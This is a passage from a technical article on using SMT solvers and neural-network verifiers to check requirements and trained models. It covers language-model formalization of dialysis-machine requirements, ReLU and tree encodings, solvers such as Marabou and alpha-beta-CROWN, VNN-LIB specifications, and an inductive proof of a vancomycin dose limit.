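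The other redundancy looks like a similar mistake. Under one requirement, the machine switches to bypass, which cuts the filter off from the dialysis fluid, if the fluid's conductivity leaves the permitted range. Another requires the conductivity to lie between 12.5 and 16.0 millisiemens per centimetre. Mashkoor lists that range among the treatment settings, whereas bypass depends on the fluid's measured conductivity. Using separate variables for the set and measured conductivity would remove the redundancy. Hall and Eiers treat a redundancy as a reason for an engineer to recheck the requirements, and both of theirs were worth rechecking. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) had already named faulty translation as one source of redundancy.

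### What the rewriting changed

Several of the 12 ambiguity-sensitive requirements had unclear endpoints. For example, the machine's air detector allows 0.2 millilitres of air in the blood line at flows of "0 to 200" millilitres a minute, and 0.3 millilitres at "200 to 400". If both ranges include 200, the two rules set different limits at that flow. The full set of requirements is still consistent, because the solver can choose a flow of 100. Only a query that requires both rules' triggers to hold exposes the conflict. The language model assigned 200 to the lower range, which is the stricter choice, but nobody with medical responsibility made that decision.

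After the rewriting, all 12 sentences produced matching translations, but this does not show that the new sentences are right. The original text requires the machine to deliver an anticoagulant "at the set rate or set volume", while the rewritten version requires "exactly the set rate", which drops the option of a set volume. Another requirement makes the blood pump stop after returning 400 millilitres of blood to the patient at the end of treatment, and the rewritten version adds that the pump "remains stopped". In Mashkoor's description, staff can restart the pump for another 400 millilitres, which the new sentence forbids unless the volume counter goes back to zero.

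Two of the reported figures do not fit the method. Hall and Eiers count 14 different readings of the anticoagulant sentence, but five translations can have at most five meanings. They also report that only 44.0% of all pairs of translations agreed before the rewriting, but at least 81% must have agreed if 52 of the 64 requirements had five matching translations each. The list of 12 flagged sentences may still be correct, but the amount of disagreement is uncertain.

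### Counterexamples as feedback

VERIMED can also check answers about what the machine must do. Hall and Eiers wrote 65 scenarios with the help of a language model and reviewed them by hand. In one, the blood flow is 90 millilitres a minute, the target is 200 and the machine is not in bypass. The machine must sound the alarm because the flow is below 70% of the target. The solver checks by refutation whether the proposed answer follows from the requirements and the scenario.

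The language model got between 46% and 54% of the scenarios right at the first attempt. It then had up to five chances to correct each rejected answer:

| Feedback after a rejected answer | Final verified accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.4% |
| A message that the answer was wrong | 58.5% |
| The violated requirements | 80.0% |
| The violated requirements and a counterexample | 98.5% |

The comparison is good evidence that a concrete case helps a language model more than a list of broken rules. The accuracy figures, however, depend on the formulas. An answer counts as correct if it follows from the formulas, even where they misstate the source document, and the counterexamples come from the same formulas. A scenario with the venous pressure below its lower limit contradicts the distance rule, so the solver would accept any answer for it.

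### The limits of a round trip

Hall and Eiers tested whether the formulas were faithful to the text by having the language model turn them back into English and then translate that English into new formulas. They used Z3 to compare the new formulas with the old ones. All 64 dialysis requirements passed. They repeated the test on 144 requirements for a pump that lets patients give themselves doses of painkiller. Of these formulas, 135 matched at once, and the other 9 matched after one round of repair. The mismatches included conditional rules that had lost their "else" branch and alarm settings with the wrong values.

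The dialysis formulas that passed include the distance rule and the conductivity range. A model that reads "p − L is at least 22.5" will write that in English and translate it back into the same formula. The ambiguity test did not flag either sentence, so the five translations of each also agreed. This agreement shows that the model is consistent with itself, but several translations by one model may share an error. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026) mention in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* that language models can overfit to common cases or leave out part of a sentence.

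Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) introduced the method in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* and applied it to 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. They warn that the check cannot detect a condition that both translations drop. In about 16% of the rules that passed, a separate program for comparing the meaning of sentences found a marked difference between the original and the reconstructed English, though that program also makes mistakes. One of the researchers read 25 of the formulas without knowing the solver's results, and found a minor error in 1 of the 14 that had passed and in 3 of the 11 that had failed. In this small sample, passing is mildly reassuring, and most failures were false alarms.

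Amster and colleagues make the check more independent. One model describes the formal text in English without being given the original requirement, and a different model compares that description with the requirement. They tested this on 3,234 pairs, some faithful and some not, in Dafny and three languages for mathematical proofs. Their score averages the share of faithful pairs accepted and the share of faulty pairs rejected. The two-step method scored 88% to 93%, compared with 80% to 84% for a single model given both texts at once. When the describing model was also given the requirement, the share of faulty pairs rejected fell by 6 to 9 points. The advantage depends on which model judges the pairs. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 91% to 95% in a single step, and a version of the two-step method improved on that by less than 4 points.

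The distance rule would probably have passed even this check, because its formula matches the listed requirement that the distance "is always at least 22.5 mmHg". That requirement means something different without the paragraph about moving the limit that surrounds it in the source document, so the reviewer needs that document as well as the list.

### Machine translations and expert ones

Some studies compare a language model's formulas with those of human specialists. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (Wang, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) used 58 requirements for nine aerospace systems from Lockheed Martin. A team had already formalized these requirements with NASA's tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, produced a property logically equivalent to the team's for 46 of the 58 (79.3%).

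Not all of the other 12 were the model's errors. For four requirements, the human team had written no property because its specification language could not express one. In another case, the team had assumed that an aircraft weighs more than zero, which is true but not in the document. Wang and colleagues also found that the human work had a constant 0 where it needed a "+1", which made the verification tool ignore inputs above 50. Expert formulas in mathematics contain errors too. *ReForm* (2025) reports that 16.4% of the human-written statements in one widely used collection and 38.5% in another have faulty meanings.

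A requirement may also have no single correct formula to compare with. In *Automating Requirements Formalization*, Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) collected 218 requirements from five sources, including 121 for a medical ventilator. For three of the five sets, they asked specialists to list every reasonable reading, and one ventilator requirement had 64. The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Flash produce up to 1,000 candidate formulas for each requirement until one matched a reading on the list. For 14% of the requirements, no candidate matched. These formulas are in temporal logic, which describes sequences of events and is harder to write than the linear arithmetic in VERIMED.

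Hundreds of candidate formulas are too many for a person to read, so Mendoza and colleagues developed ARTEMIS, a system that shows the user short examples of behaviour instead. The user accepts or rejects each one. Where possible, ARTEMIS chooses examples so that either answer eliminates about half of the remaining candidates. In simulations where an expert's formula supplied the answers in place of a user, it never needed more than 11 examples for a requirement. The air detector would need only one, in which the flow is exactly 200 millilitres a minute and the line contains 0.25 millilitres of air. A clinician would have to decide whether the machine should stop in that case.

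## Turning a trained model into constraints and solving them

Once the requirements have passed their audit, the trained model joins them as a further set of constraints.

### Neural networks

A standard neural network computes in layers. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights, sums the products and adds a constant called the bias. For a neuron with two inputs, the result is z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. The neuron then applies an activation function to z and passes the output to the next layer. Many networks use ReLU, which outputs h = max(0, z).

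Training sets the weights and biases, and they stay fixed while someone verifies the network. Every product in the equation for z is therefore a fixed number times a variable, so the equation is linear. ReLU adds a condition: if z is positive then h = z, else h = 0. In SMT-LIB, a user writes it with `ite`, short for "if-then-else":

```
(assert (= h (ite (>= z 0.0) z 0.0)))
```

A network with 300 ReLU neurons becomes 300 linear equations and 300 conditions that each set a neuron's output to the larger of zero and its input, plus one equation for each output of the network. This encoding is exact over the real numbers, but the deployed network rounds its results.

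Mixed-integer programming solvers, which handle linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers, need a different encoding. It uses a variable d that is either 0 or 1, and a large constant M:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ M·d,  h ≤ z + M·(1 − d)

If d is 1, these constraints force h to equal z, and if d is 0, they force h to be 0. M has to be larger than the absolute value of any z that can occur. If it is too small, the constraints exclude real cases, and the solver may prove a requirement that the model violates. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used a version of this encoding to run the commercial solver Gurobi on neural networks.

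### Trees and quantized networks

A decision tree asks a series of questions about its input and ends at a leaf, which holds the answer. For the hospital pump, a small tree could choose the rate from the pain score s and the weight w:

```
(ite (< s 7.0)
     (ite (< w 60.0) 1.5 2.0)
     4.0)
```

Most practical tree models combine many trees. *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances* (2020) treats such a model as the sum of the values at the leaves an input reaches, which covers both gradient boosted trees and random forests. In the constraints, the user writes one nested `ite` term for each tree and adds the terms together.

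*Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) applies this encoding to a model of lateral spreading, the sideways movement of soil in an earthquake. The model's 100 trees of depth 5 could have up to 100 × 2⁵ = 3,200 leaves, and they had 2,380. XGBoost, which trained the trees, compares numbers in 32-bit floating point, which stores 0.1 as about 0.1000000015. The encoding rounds each threshold the same way so that the solver does not send an input down the wrong branch.

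The trees' outputs add up to a logit, a score that a curved function, the sigmoid, turns into a probability. The sigmoid always increases and equals 0.5 at 0, so the probability is above 0.5 exactly when the sum is above 0. The user can check whether the sum is above 0 and leave the sigmoid out of the constraints.

*Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019) uses a different encoding, with one formula for each leaf. Each formula joins the decisions on the path to its leaf with "and", and the tree is the "or" of these formulas. At most one of them can hold for any input. *On Symbolically Encoding the Behavior of Random Forests* (2020) similarly treats a tree as a true/false function of its decisions, and a forest as a majority vote.

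These encodings suit general solvers because each question compares a single input with a constant. If the solver tries the case where s is below 3, its arithmetic component can immediately rule out every leaf in every tree that needs s to be at least 7. In a neural network, each neuron in the later layers depends on weighted sums of many earlier ones, so much less usually follows from a single choice. Large ensembles can still be hard, because the solver may have to check many combinations of leaves. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes several SMT-based tools for trees, including VeriGB, which is built on Z3.

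Quantized networks store their weights as small integers to save memory and time. Their arithmetic uses fixed-width integers, so the natural logic for encoding them is QF_BV, the logic of bit-vectors. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) converts a network by multiplying each weight by 2^f and dropping the fractional part, where f sets the precision. With f = 4, a weight of 0.4 becomes 6.4 and then 6, which represents 0.375. After each layer, the network clamps the values between 0 and an upper limit.

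The vectors have to be wide enough to avoid overflow that would not occur in the real network. The product of two 8-bit numbers needs up to 16 bits, and the sum of 100 such products needs up to 23. Multiplication makes bit-vector constraints slow to solve, so *Neural Model Checking* replaces it with shifts and additions. For example, 6x is 4x + 2x, which is x shifted left by two places plus x shifted left by one. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) computes the range of each neuron, then deletes the branches of the activation function that the neuron can never reach.

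### Two neurons by hand

A network with one input and two ReLU neurons is enough to show how the main methods differ. The input x lies between 0 and 1, and the network computes:

h₁ = ReLU(2x − 1)
h₂ = ReLU(1 − 2x)
y = h₁ + h₂

The requirement is that y is at most 1. In SMT-LIB, the network and the query look like this:

```
(set-logic QF_LRA)
(define-fun relu ((z Real)) Real (ite (>= z 0.0) z 0.0))
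(declare-const x  Real)
(declare-const z1 Real)
(declare-const z2 Real)
(declare-const h1 Real)
(declare-const h2 Real)
(declare-const y  Real)

(assert (<= 0.0 x 1.0))                      ; input range
(assert (= z1 (- (* 2.0 x) 1.0)))            ; one equation per neuron
(assert (= z2 (- 1.0 (* 2.0 x))))
(assert (= h1 (relu z1)))
(assert (= h2 (relu z2)))
(assert (= y (+ h1 h2)))                     ; output

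(push 1)
(assert (not (<= y 1.0)))
(check-sat)                                  ; unsat: y is at most 1
(pop 1)

(push 1)
(assert (not (<= y 0.9)))
(check-sat)                                  ; sat, for instance x = 0.0
(pop 1)
```

The simplest way to try to prove the requirement by hand is to track ranges. As x goes from 0 to 1, both 2x − 1 and 1 − 2x stay between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1. Adding these ranges gives y ≤ 2. This bound is true but too loose, because tracking the ranges separately loses the fact that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same x. They cannot both be 1, since h₁ reaches 1 only at x = 1 and h₂ only at x = 0.

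Splitting the problem into two cases proves the requirement. If 2x − 1 is at least 0, then h₁ = 2x − 1 and h₂ = 0, so y = 2x − 1, which is at most 1. If 2x − 1 is negative, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1 − 2x, so y = 1 − 2x, which is also at most 1.

A third proof needs no cases. Between z = −1 and z = 1, the graph of ReLU never rises above the line joining its endpoints, so h ≤ (z + 1)/2. Substituting the two expressions for z gives h₁ ≤ x and h₂ ≤ 1 − x, and adding these gives y ≤ x + 1 − x = 1.

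### Case splitting in a general solver

Z3 solves the script by splitting it into cases. Its search engine guesses whether z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 are true, and every guess turns an `ite` into a plain linear equation. For the query y > 1, there are four combinations:

| z₁ ≥ 0 | z₂ ≥ 0 | What follows | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | x = 0.5 and y = 0 | y is not above 1 |
| true | false | y = 2x − 1 | x would have to be above 1 |
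| false | true | y = 1 − 2x | x would have to be below 0 |
| false | false | z₁ and z₂ are both negative | z₂ is always −z₁ |

All four fail, so the answer is "unsat", though the solver may reach it without trying every row.

But n ReLU neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive states, and 300 neurons give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) says direct SMT encodings do not scale to realistic networks because of this growth. Each neuron adds an "or" to the formula, and the solver has to handle all of them.

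### Delaying the splits: Reluplex and Marabou

Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017, avoids many of these splits by handling ReLU within the arithmetic solver. It extends the simplex method, which starts with a value for every variable and then repairs the values that break a bound. Reluplex stores each neuron as two variables, z before the ReLU and h after it, and at first allows h to differ from ReLU(z). It then repairs mismatched pairs in the same way as values that break a bound.

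Suppose the question for the two-neuron network is whether y can be at least 0.5. The repairs could run as follows, starting from x = 0.5, where all the other variables are 0:

1. The output y is too small, so the procedure raises it to 0.5. To keep y = h₁ + h₂ true, it also raises h₁ to 0.5.
2. Now h₁ is 0.5 but z₁ is still 0, which breaks the first ReLU. The procedure raises z₁ to 0.5.
3. Since z₁ = 2x − 1, the input x has to move to 0.75, and z₂ = 1 − 2x moves to −0.5.
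4. The second ReLU still holds, because ReLU(−0.5) = 0 = h₂. Every constraint is satisfied, so the answer is "sat".

The procedure did not have to split into cases for either neuron, but it does split on a ReLU that it keeps having to repair. Katz and colleagues set the threshold at five repairs of one pair. For the query y > 1, where no repair can succeed, a single split on the sign of z₁ is enough. If z₁ is at least 0, z₂ cannot be positive, so h₂ is 0 without a second split. In networks with 300 ReLUs, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of them determined which case applied to each of the others.

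They compared Reluplex with general solvers on two networks from a prototype system for avoiding aircraft collisions. The eight queries each asked whether one output could reach a given value, and the true answer was always "sat". Each solver had four hours for each query:

| Solver | Queries solved, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Z3 | 0 |
| CVC4 | 0 |
| Yices | 2 |
| MathSat | 2 |
| Gurobi | 3 |
| Reluplex | 8 |

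Reluplex took at most 93 seconds per query. Katz and colleagues blame the SMT solvers' poor results on their lack of direct support for ReLU and use of exact arithmetic. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, which is much faster but does not guarantee soundness. The comparison explains why researchers began building dedicated verifiers, but it is too small and too old to show how current versions of Z3 perform. None of the eight queries tested whether a solver could prove a requirement.

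Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex but has since replaced Reluplex's central procedure with DeepSoI, which *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes. DeepSoI adds up how far the current values are from satisfying each ReLU and tries to reduce this total to 0. If the total reaches 0, the values satisfy the whole network. Otherwise, Marabou splits on the neuron that seems to influence the total most.

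Marabou now also computes bounds through the network each time the search reaches a new state. These bounds may show that a neuron is always active or always inactive, so the search doesn't have to split on it later. Splits now only tighten the bounds of existing variables instead of adding equations. In measurements by Wu and colleagues, this change alone more than halved the running time of Marabou's simplex engine.

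Users can also enter constraints by hand through Marabou's Python interface, which helps with models that do not fit the usual file formats. Researchers used it to check whether Decima, a learned scheduler for computing clusters, meets the fairness requirement that users cannot get their jobs scheduled earlier by misreporting the resources they need. Marabou proved this for most of the job profiles the researchers examined but found violations in others.

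### Bound propagation with branch and bound

The proof that used h₁ ≤ x and h₂ ≤ 1 − x is an example of bound propagation. A verifier that uses it first computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u for the value z of every neuron. If l is at least 0, then h = z, and if u is at most 0, then h = 0, both of which are linear. Only neurons whose range includes both positive and negative values, called unstable neurons, need an approximation.

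Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, build on a method called CROWN, which replaces each unstable ReLU by two straight lines:

αz ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),  with α between 0 and 1

CROWN works backwards from the output, substituting these lines layer by layer until it has bounded the output by a linear expression in the inputs. The maximum of that expression is easy to find, because it occurs when each input is at one end of its range. Terms can cancel during the substitution, as x did in the example, but they can't cancel with simple ranges, which don't record that two values depend on the same input.

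Any slope α from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower bound, but some slopes give tighter bounds than others. For the two-neuron network, a slope of 1 for h₁ and 0 for h₂ gives y ≥ 2x − 1, which can be as low as −1. Equal slopes give y ≥ 0, and 0 is the exact minimum of y. The α in α,β-CROWN refers to these slopes. The verifier improves them by gradient ascent, taking small steps in the direction that raises the bound.

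Even the best lines can be too loose to prove a true requirement. Duong and colleagues use a network with two inputs, a from −1 to 1 and b from −2 to 2:

g₁ = ReLU(1 − 0.5a + 0.5b)
g₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)
t = g₂ − g₁ − 1

The output t never exceeds −0.5. To prove that it is at most −0.25, a verifier can use branch and bound:

1. Bound the whole problem. With the best slope, 2/3 for g₁, the lines give t ≤ 0, which does not settle the question.
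2. Branch on an unstable neuron, here g₂, to get two smaller problems.
3. Bound the inactive case. With g₂ = 0, t is −g₁ − 1, which is at most −1.
4. Bound the active case. With g₂ = a + b − 1 and a slope of 1 for g₁, t is at most 1.5a + 0.5b − 3, which is at most −0.5.

Both cases meet the requirement, so the proof is finished. If a bound had still been too loose, the verifier would have split that case again on another neuron. Once it has split every unstable neuron, each remaining case is linear. If it finds an actual input that breaks the requirement, it stops and returns "sat".

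The β in α,β-CROWN deals with a weakness of this scheme. Suppose the verifier splits the two-neuron network into cases, one of which is 2x − 1 ≥ 0. In that case h₁ = 2x − 1 and h₂ ≥ 0, so y ≥ 2x − 1. Plain bound propagation still lets x range from 0 to 1, which gives a lower bound of −1 on y, although the split has ruled out every x below 0.5. Wang and colleagues subtract β(2x − 1) from the bound, for some β ≥ 0. The bound remains true because 2x − 1 is not negative in this case. With β = 1, the bound becomes y ≥ 0.

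With a single input, the verifier could have narrowed the range of x. But a condition on a neuron deep inside a large network does not usually translate into a range for any one input. Older verifiers passed such conditions to a linear programming solver, which is accurate but slow and hard to run on graphics processors, where CROWN runs well. Wang and colleagues report that, on a set of image-recognition problems, β-CROWN with branch and bound was up to a thousand times faster than methods based on linear programming.

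Developers have since extended α,β-CROWN beyond simple ReLU networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists support for convolutional layers, transformers and functions such as sigmoid and tanh. For smaller networks, the verifier can also combine its bounds with mixed-integer programming.

### NeuralSAT

Branch and bound resembles the search in a SAT solver, but a basic version does not record why each case failed. Duong and colleagues developed NeuralSAT to add clause learning, which SAT solvers use to record the cause of a contradiction. NeuralSAT uses the DPLL(T) design, with one true/false variable for each neuron to represent whether it is active. The search engine tries values for these variables, and the theory solver uses bounds and linear programming to check whether a violation is still possible.

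They illustrate the method on the network above, with the easier requirement that t is at most 0. NeuralSAT searches for a case with t > 0:

| Round | Neurons already settled | Bound | What NeuralSAT does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | t ≤ 1 | guesses that g₂ is inactive |
| 2 | g₂ inactive | t ≤ −1 | learns that g₂ must be active |
| 3 | g₂ active | t ≤ 0.5 | finds g₁ ≥ 0.5, so g₁ must be active |
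| 4 | both active | t ≤ −0.5 | has no guess left to change and returns "unsat" |

In the third round, the bounds determine the state of g₁ without a guess. The example is too small to show how much work learned clauses can save. NeuralSAT also restarts the search when it seems stuck, but keeps the clauses it has learned. On a set of difficult problems, Duong and colleagues found that clause learning and restarts together let NeuralSAT verify 53% more problems.

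Learned contradictions can also help with later queries. A user typically runs many queries with different distances to find how far an input can change before a network's answer changes. If a combination of active and inactive neurons is impossible for all inputs within a distance of 0.1, it is also impossible within 0.05. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, added this reuse to Marabou and made it up to 1.9 times faster. The reuse is sound only if the new query is at least as strict as the old one, so contradictions learned at the smaller distance can't safely be reused at the larger one.

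### VNN-LIB

Marabou, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT read the network from a file in ONNX, a common format for exchanging trained models, and the requirement from a second file in VNN-LIB, so they do not need the network as a list of SMT-LIB equations. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains that this separation lets people verify the same model file they deploy, instead of a translated copy.

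A VNN-LIB specification describes a counterexample. It states which inputs are allowed and which outputs would be violations, and the verifier searches for an input that meets both conditions. "Unsat" therefore means that the requirement holds. For the two-neuron network, the specification in version 2.0 is as follows, after an opening line that gives the version:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [1])
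  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 1.0))                        ; the violation
```

The user has to negate the requirement by hand. If they write `(<= Y[0] 1.0)` by mistake, the verifier searches for an input that meets the requirement. It then returns "sat" for this correct network, and "unsat" for a network that breaks the limit on every input.

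Negation is more complicated for local robustness, the property that a network's answer stays the same for every input within a set distance of a chosen one. For an image of the digit 3, the score for 3 must stay above the scores for the other nine digits. The negation is that the score for 0 is at least as high as the score for 3, or the score for 1 is, and so on for all nine.

Version 1.0 was a subset of SMT-LIB. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, point out that it could refer to only one network at a time and not to the neurons inside it. Specifications were long because every input needed its own lines. A robustness property for a small image took a couple of thousand lines, although its mathematical definition fits on one. The syntax had no formal definition, so different verifiers accepted slightly different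 versions of the language.

The restriction to one network rules out many natural requirements. A hospital might want to know that a higher pain score never leads to a lower dose for a patient of the same weight. This compares the model's answers to two different inputs, so the specification needs two copies of the network. Users of version 1.0 had to merge the copies into one ONNX file, which meant that they no longer verified the file they deployed. In version 2.0, they can declare the second copy directly:

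```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [2])                ; weight, pain score
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input  U real [2])
  (declare-output V real [1]))
(assert (== X[0] U[0]))                      ; same weight
(assert (<= X[1] U[1]))                      ; second pain score as high or higher
(assert (> Y[0] V[0]))                       ; but a lower dose
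```

A full specification would also limit the weights and pain scores. The `equal-to` line means both names refer to the same model, so a verifier can reuse bounds from one copy for the other. A similar declaration, `isomorphic-to`, is for networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining.

In December 2025, *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced a version that adds support for networks with several inputs and outputs, access to hidden neurons, a formal grammar and a precise definition of what each query means. Each input and output now has a type. With `float32`, the query is about the rounded arithmetic the network performs. With `real`, the verifier may treat the network as a function over the real numbers. Many verifiers already did this implicitly, and Roy and colleagues warn that the result may then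 be wrong for the deployed network.

Support for version 2.0 is still partial. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main part of the 2026 competition came with a version 2.0 specification, but verifiers fell back on version 1.0 when they could not parse something. Other tools let users write requirements in a richer language and translate them automatically. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) presents one that supports nine verifiers and can produce both SMT-LIB and VNN-LIB. The tool also handles support vector machines, an older type of classifier, by rewriting them as neural networks.

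### When plain Z3 is enough

The number of unstable neurons, those whose input z can be either positive or negative, is a better guide to whether Z3 can handle a network than the total number of neurons. A user can find them by first computing the range of each neuron. The others can go into the script as plain equations, h = z or h = 0. A network with 20 unstable neurons has at most about a million cases, which is reasonable to try in Z3. Narrower input ranges usually leave fewer neurons unstable, so a user can also divide the inputs into smaller regions and run one query for each.

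Adding linear bounds to the script can save Z3 much of the splitting. For the two-neuron network, these would be:

```
(assert (<= h1 x))
(assert (<= h2 (- 1.0 x)))
```

Both bounds follow from the existing constraints, so they cannot change the answer. But they let the arithmetic solver refute y > 1 before the search has chosen a sign for either neuron. The user has to calculate such bounds carefully, because a wrong one would exclude real cases and could produce a false proof.

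Z3 is also a sensible first choice for tree ensembles and for small models that form part of a larger set of rules. A query might combine a network with the nonlinear formula for a vehicle's stopping distance, an integer counter in the controller and several conditional requirements. Z3 accepts all of these in one script and can return an unsat core. Most dedicated verifiers take a network with simple conditions on its inputs and outputs.

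The user should test the encoding before relying on any result. One way is to fix the inputs to known values, solve for the output and compare it with the real model's output. For the two-neuron network, x = 0.25 must give y = 0.5. A few dozen such comparisons will catch most swapped weights, missing biases and inputs in the wrong order.

If Z3 runs out of time, which tool to try next depends on the model and the hardware. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) contrasts Marabou, which runs on ordinary processors, with α,β-CROWN, which uses graphics processors for bound propagation. Marabou is convenient for medium-sized networks with unusual linear constraints, since users can add these constraints in Python. α,β-CROWN is better suited to large image networks because it can bound many cases at once.

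## Healthcare: proving a dose limit for all time

Each query so far covers a single decision. Drug dosing requires checking a sequence of decisions, because doses accumulate. A dose that is harmless on its own can be dangerous if much of the previous one is still in the blood, so a controller whose first dose is safe may still cause an overdose with its tenth.

Induction extends a check on one dose to any number of doses. A user could instead put ten copies of the network into one script and pass the drug level from each copy to the next, but that would prove only the first ten doses safe, and each copy would add its neurons to the search.

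### One dose at a time

The following example is simplified and does not describe a real drug. A controller gives a dose at regular intervals, and half the drug in the blood disappears between one dose and the next. If c is the present level in milligrams per litre and r is the rise caused by the dose, then

next level = 0.5c + r

The limit is 20 mg/L. A network chooses the dose from the level, so r depends on c. Suppose a solver proves that, for every c from 0 to 20, r is at least 0 and at most 20 − 0.5c. The next level is then at most 0.5c + 20 − 0.5c = 20, and the rest follows by induction:

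1. The patient starts with a level between 0 and 20.
2. Whenever the level is between 0 and 20 at one dose, it is between 0 and 20 at the next.
3. The level is therefore within the limit at the second dose, hence at the third, and so on without end.

A property that holds at the start and that every step preserves is called an inductive invariant. The solver has to prove only the second line, which involves one copy of the network. In this script, the network is a single ReLU neuron that causes a rise of max(0, 18 − c):

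```
(set-logic QF_LRA)
(declare-const c Real)                       ; level now, mg/L
(define-fun rise ((x Real)) Real             ; the network
  (ite (>= (- 18.0 x) 0.0) (- 18.0 x) 0.0))
(define-fun next ((x Real)) Real
  (+ (* 0.5 x) (rise x)))

(assert (<= 0.0 c 20.0))
(assert (not (<= 0.0 (next c) 20.0)))
(check-sat)                                  ; unsat
```

The highest possible next level is 18, which occurs when c is 0.

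The solver can answer "sat" to this query even when the controller is safe. Suppose another network causes a rise of 5 at levels up to 15, and of 12 at higher levels. The solver could return c = 18, because 9 + 12 = 21. But if a patient starts with no drug in the blood, the level rises to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75, and never exceeds 10. The level therefore stays below 20, even though "at most 20" is not an inductive invariant for this network. "At most 10" is one, since 0.5 × 10 + 5 = 10, and it implies the limit of 20. However, the proof then covers only patients who start at 10 or below. Someone usually has to find such a stronger invariant by reasoning about the system.

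The example also leaves out what happens between doses. After a patient swallows a drug, its level in the body rises for a while before it falls, so a proof about a more realistic model of the patient has to cover the peak.

### Vancomycert

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) gives such a proof for a network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections. Too much can damage the kidneys, and too little may leave the infection uncured. The paper cites a study of hospital patients in which 31.7% suffered kidney damage from the drug.

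Their patient is a one-compartment model, which treats the body as a single well-mixed volume. A dose D taken by mouth produces this concentration after time t:

C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V·(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

Here V is the volume, and kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and removes the drug. The concentration peaks at t = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ) and then falls. The total level is the sum of the contributions from all doses so far.

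The network takes five inputs (drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight) and outputs one value, the dose, every 12 hours. It has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLU neurons. Sirman and colleagues simulated 50 patients for 24 days with a hand-written rule choosing the doses, then trained the network to imitate the roughly 2,400 resulting decisions.

The property they verified is about one dose. For every concentration c from 0 to the safe limit L,

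c + (peak that the new dose would cause on its own) ≤ L

The exponentials in the formula for the peak contain only the patient's constants, so the peak is the dose times a fixed number, and Marabou can check the property as a linear constraint. The exponentials are generally irrational, so the researchers rounded them in the safe direction before giving them to Marabou.

A second paper on the same case, *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026), includes a file that sets the constants for one patient to kₐ = 4.5, kₑ = 3.5, V = 10 and L = 30. With these values, a dose has its peak effect after about 0.25 units of time, when it raises the drug level by 0.0415 times the size of the dose. The property then allows a dose of up to about 722 for a patient with no drug in the blood, and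 up to about 361 for a patient whose level is 15.

Marabou found no violation for any patient aged 18 to 89 who weighs 50 to 100 kilograms, with a temperature of 36.5 to 40 °C and 7,500 to 20,000 white cells per microlitre. Sirman and colleagues give no run times, so the case gives little indication of how long such a check takes.

The researchers had to treat levels close to the limit separately. Negating "the total is at most L" gives a strict inequality, which Marabou does not support, so they required the total to be less than L instead. No dose can meet that requirement for a patient already at the limit. From 99% of the limit upwards, they therefore required a dose below 0.001, which they count as zero. A real device would have to round such doses down to zero.

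### From one dose to all time

The step from one dose to an unlimited number is a proof in Rocq, a proof assistant like Lean. It proceeds by induction on the number of doses:

1. Until the newest dose, the level is within the limit, by the induction hypothesis.
2. After the newest dose, the contributions of all earlier doses only fall, provided the interval between doses is at least as long as the time to the peak. Together they never exceed c, the level at the moment of the dose.
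3. The newest dose adds at most its own peak.
4. The sum of c and that peak is at most L, by the property Marabou checked.

Unlike the simplified example, this argument also covers every moment between doses. The Rocq proof by Daggitt and colleagues is about 1,200 lines long and uses existing libraries for derivatives, limits and exponentials. It also confirms that the rounded exponentials bound the true ones. Daggitt and colleagues know of no earlier proof in a general-purpose proof assistant that covers a continuous system with a neural controller for all time.

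Other tools automatically follow a network and its surroundings forward in time, but their approximation errors grow with each step, and Daggitt and colleagues note that these tools rarely get beyond a few hundred steps. At 12-hour intervals, 200 steps cover 100 days, longer than most courses of antibiotics. For this drug, avoiding growing errors may therefore be a more important advantage of the induction than its unlimited horizon.

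The Rocq theorem holds for any network with the one-dose property and for any positive kₐ and kₑ that differ from each other. Retraining the network or changing the constants for a different patient therefore requires a new Marabou run, but no new Rocq proof.

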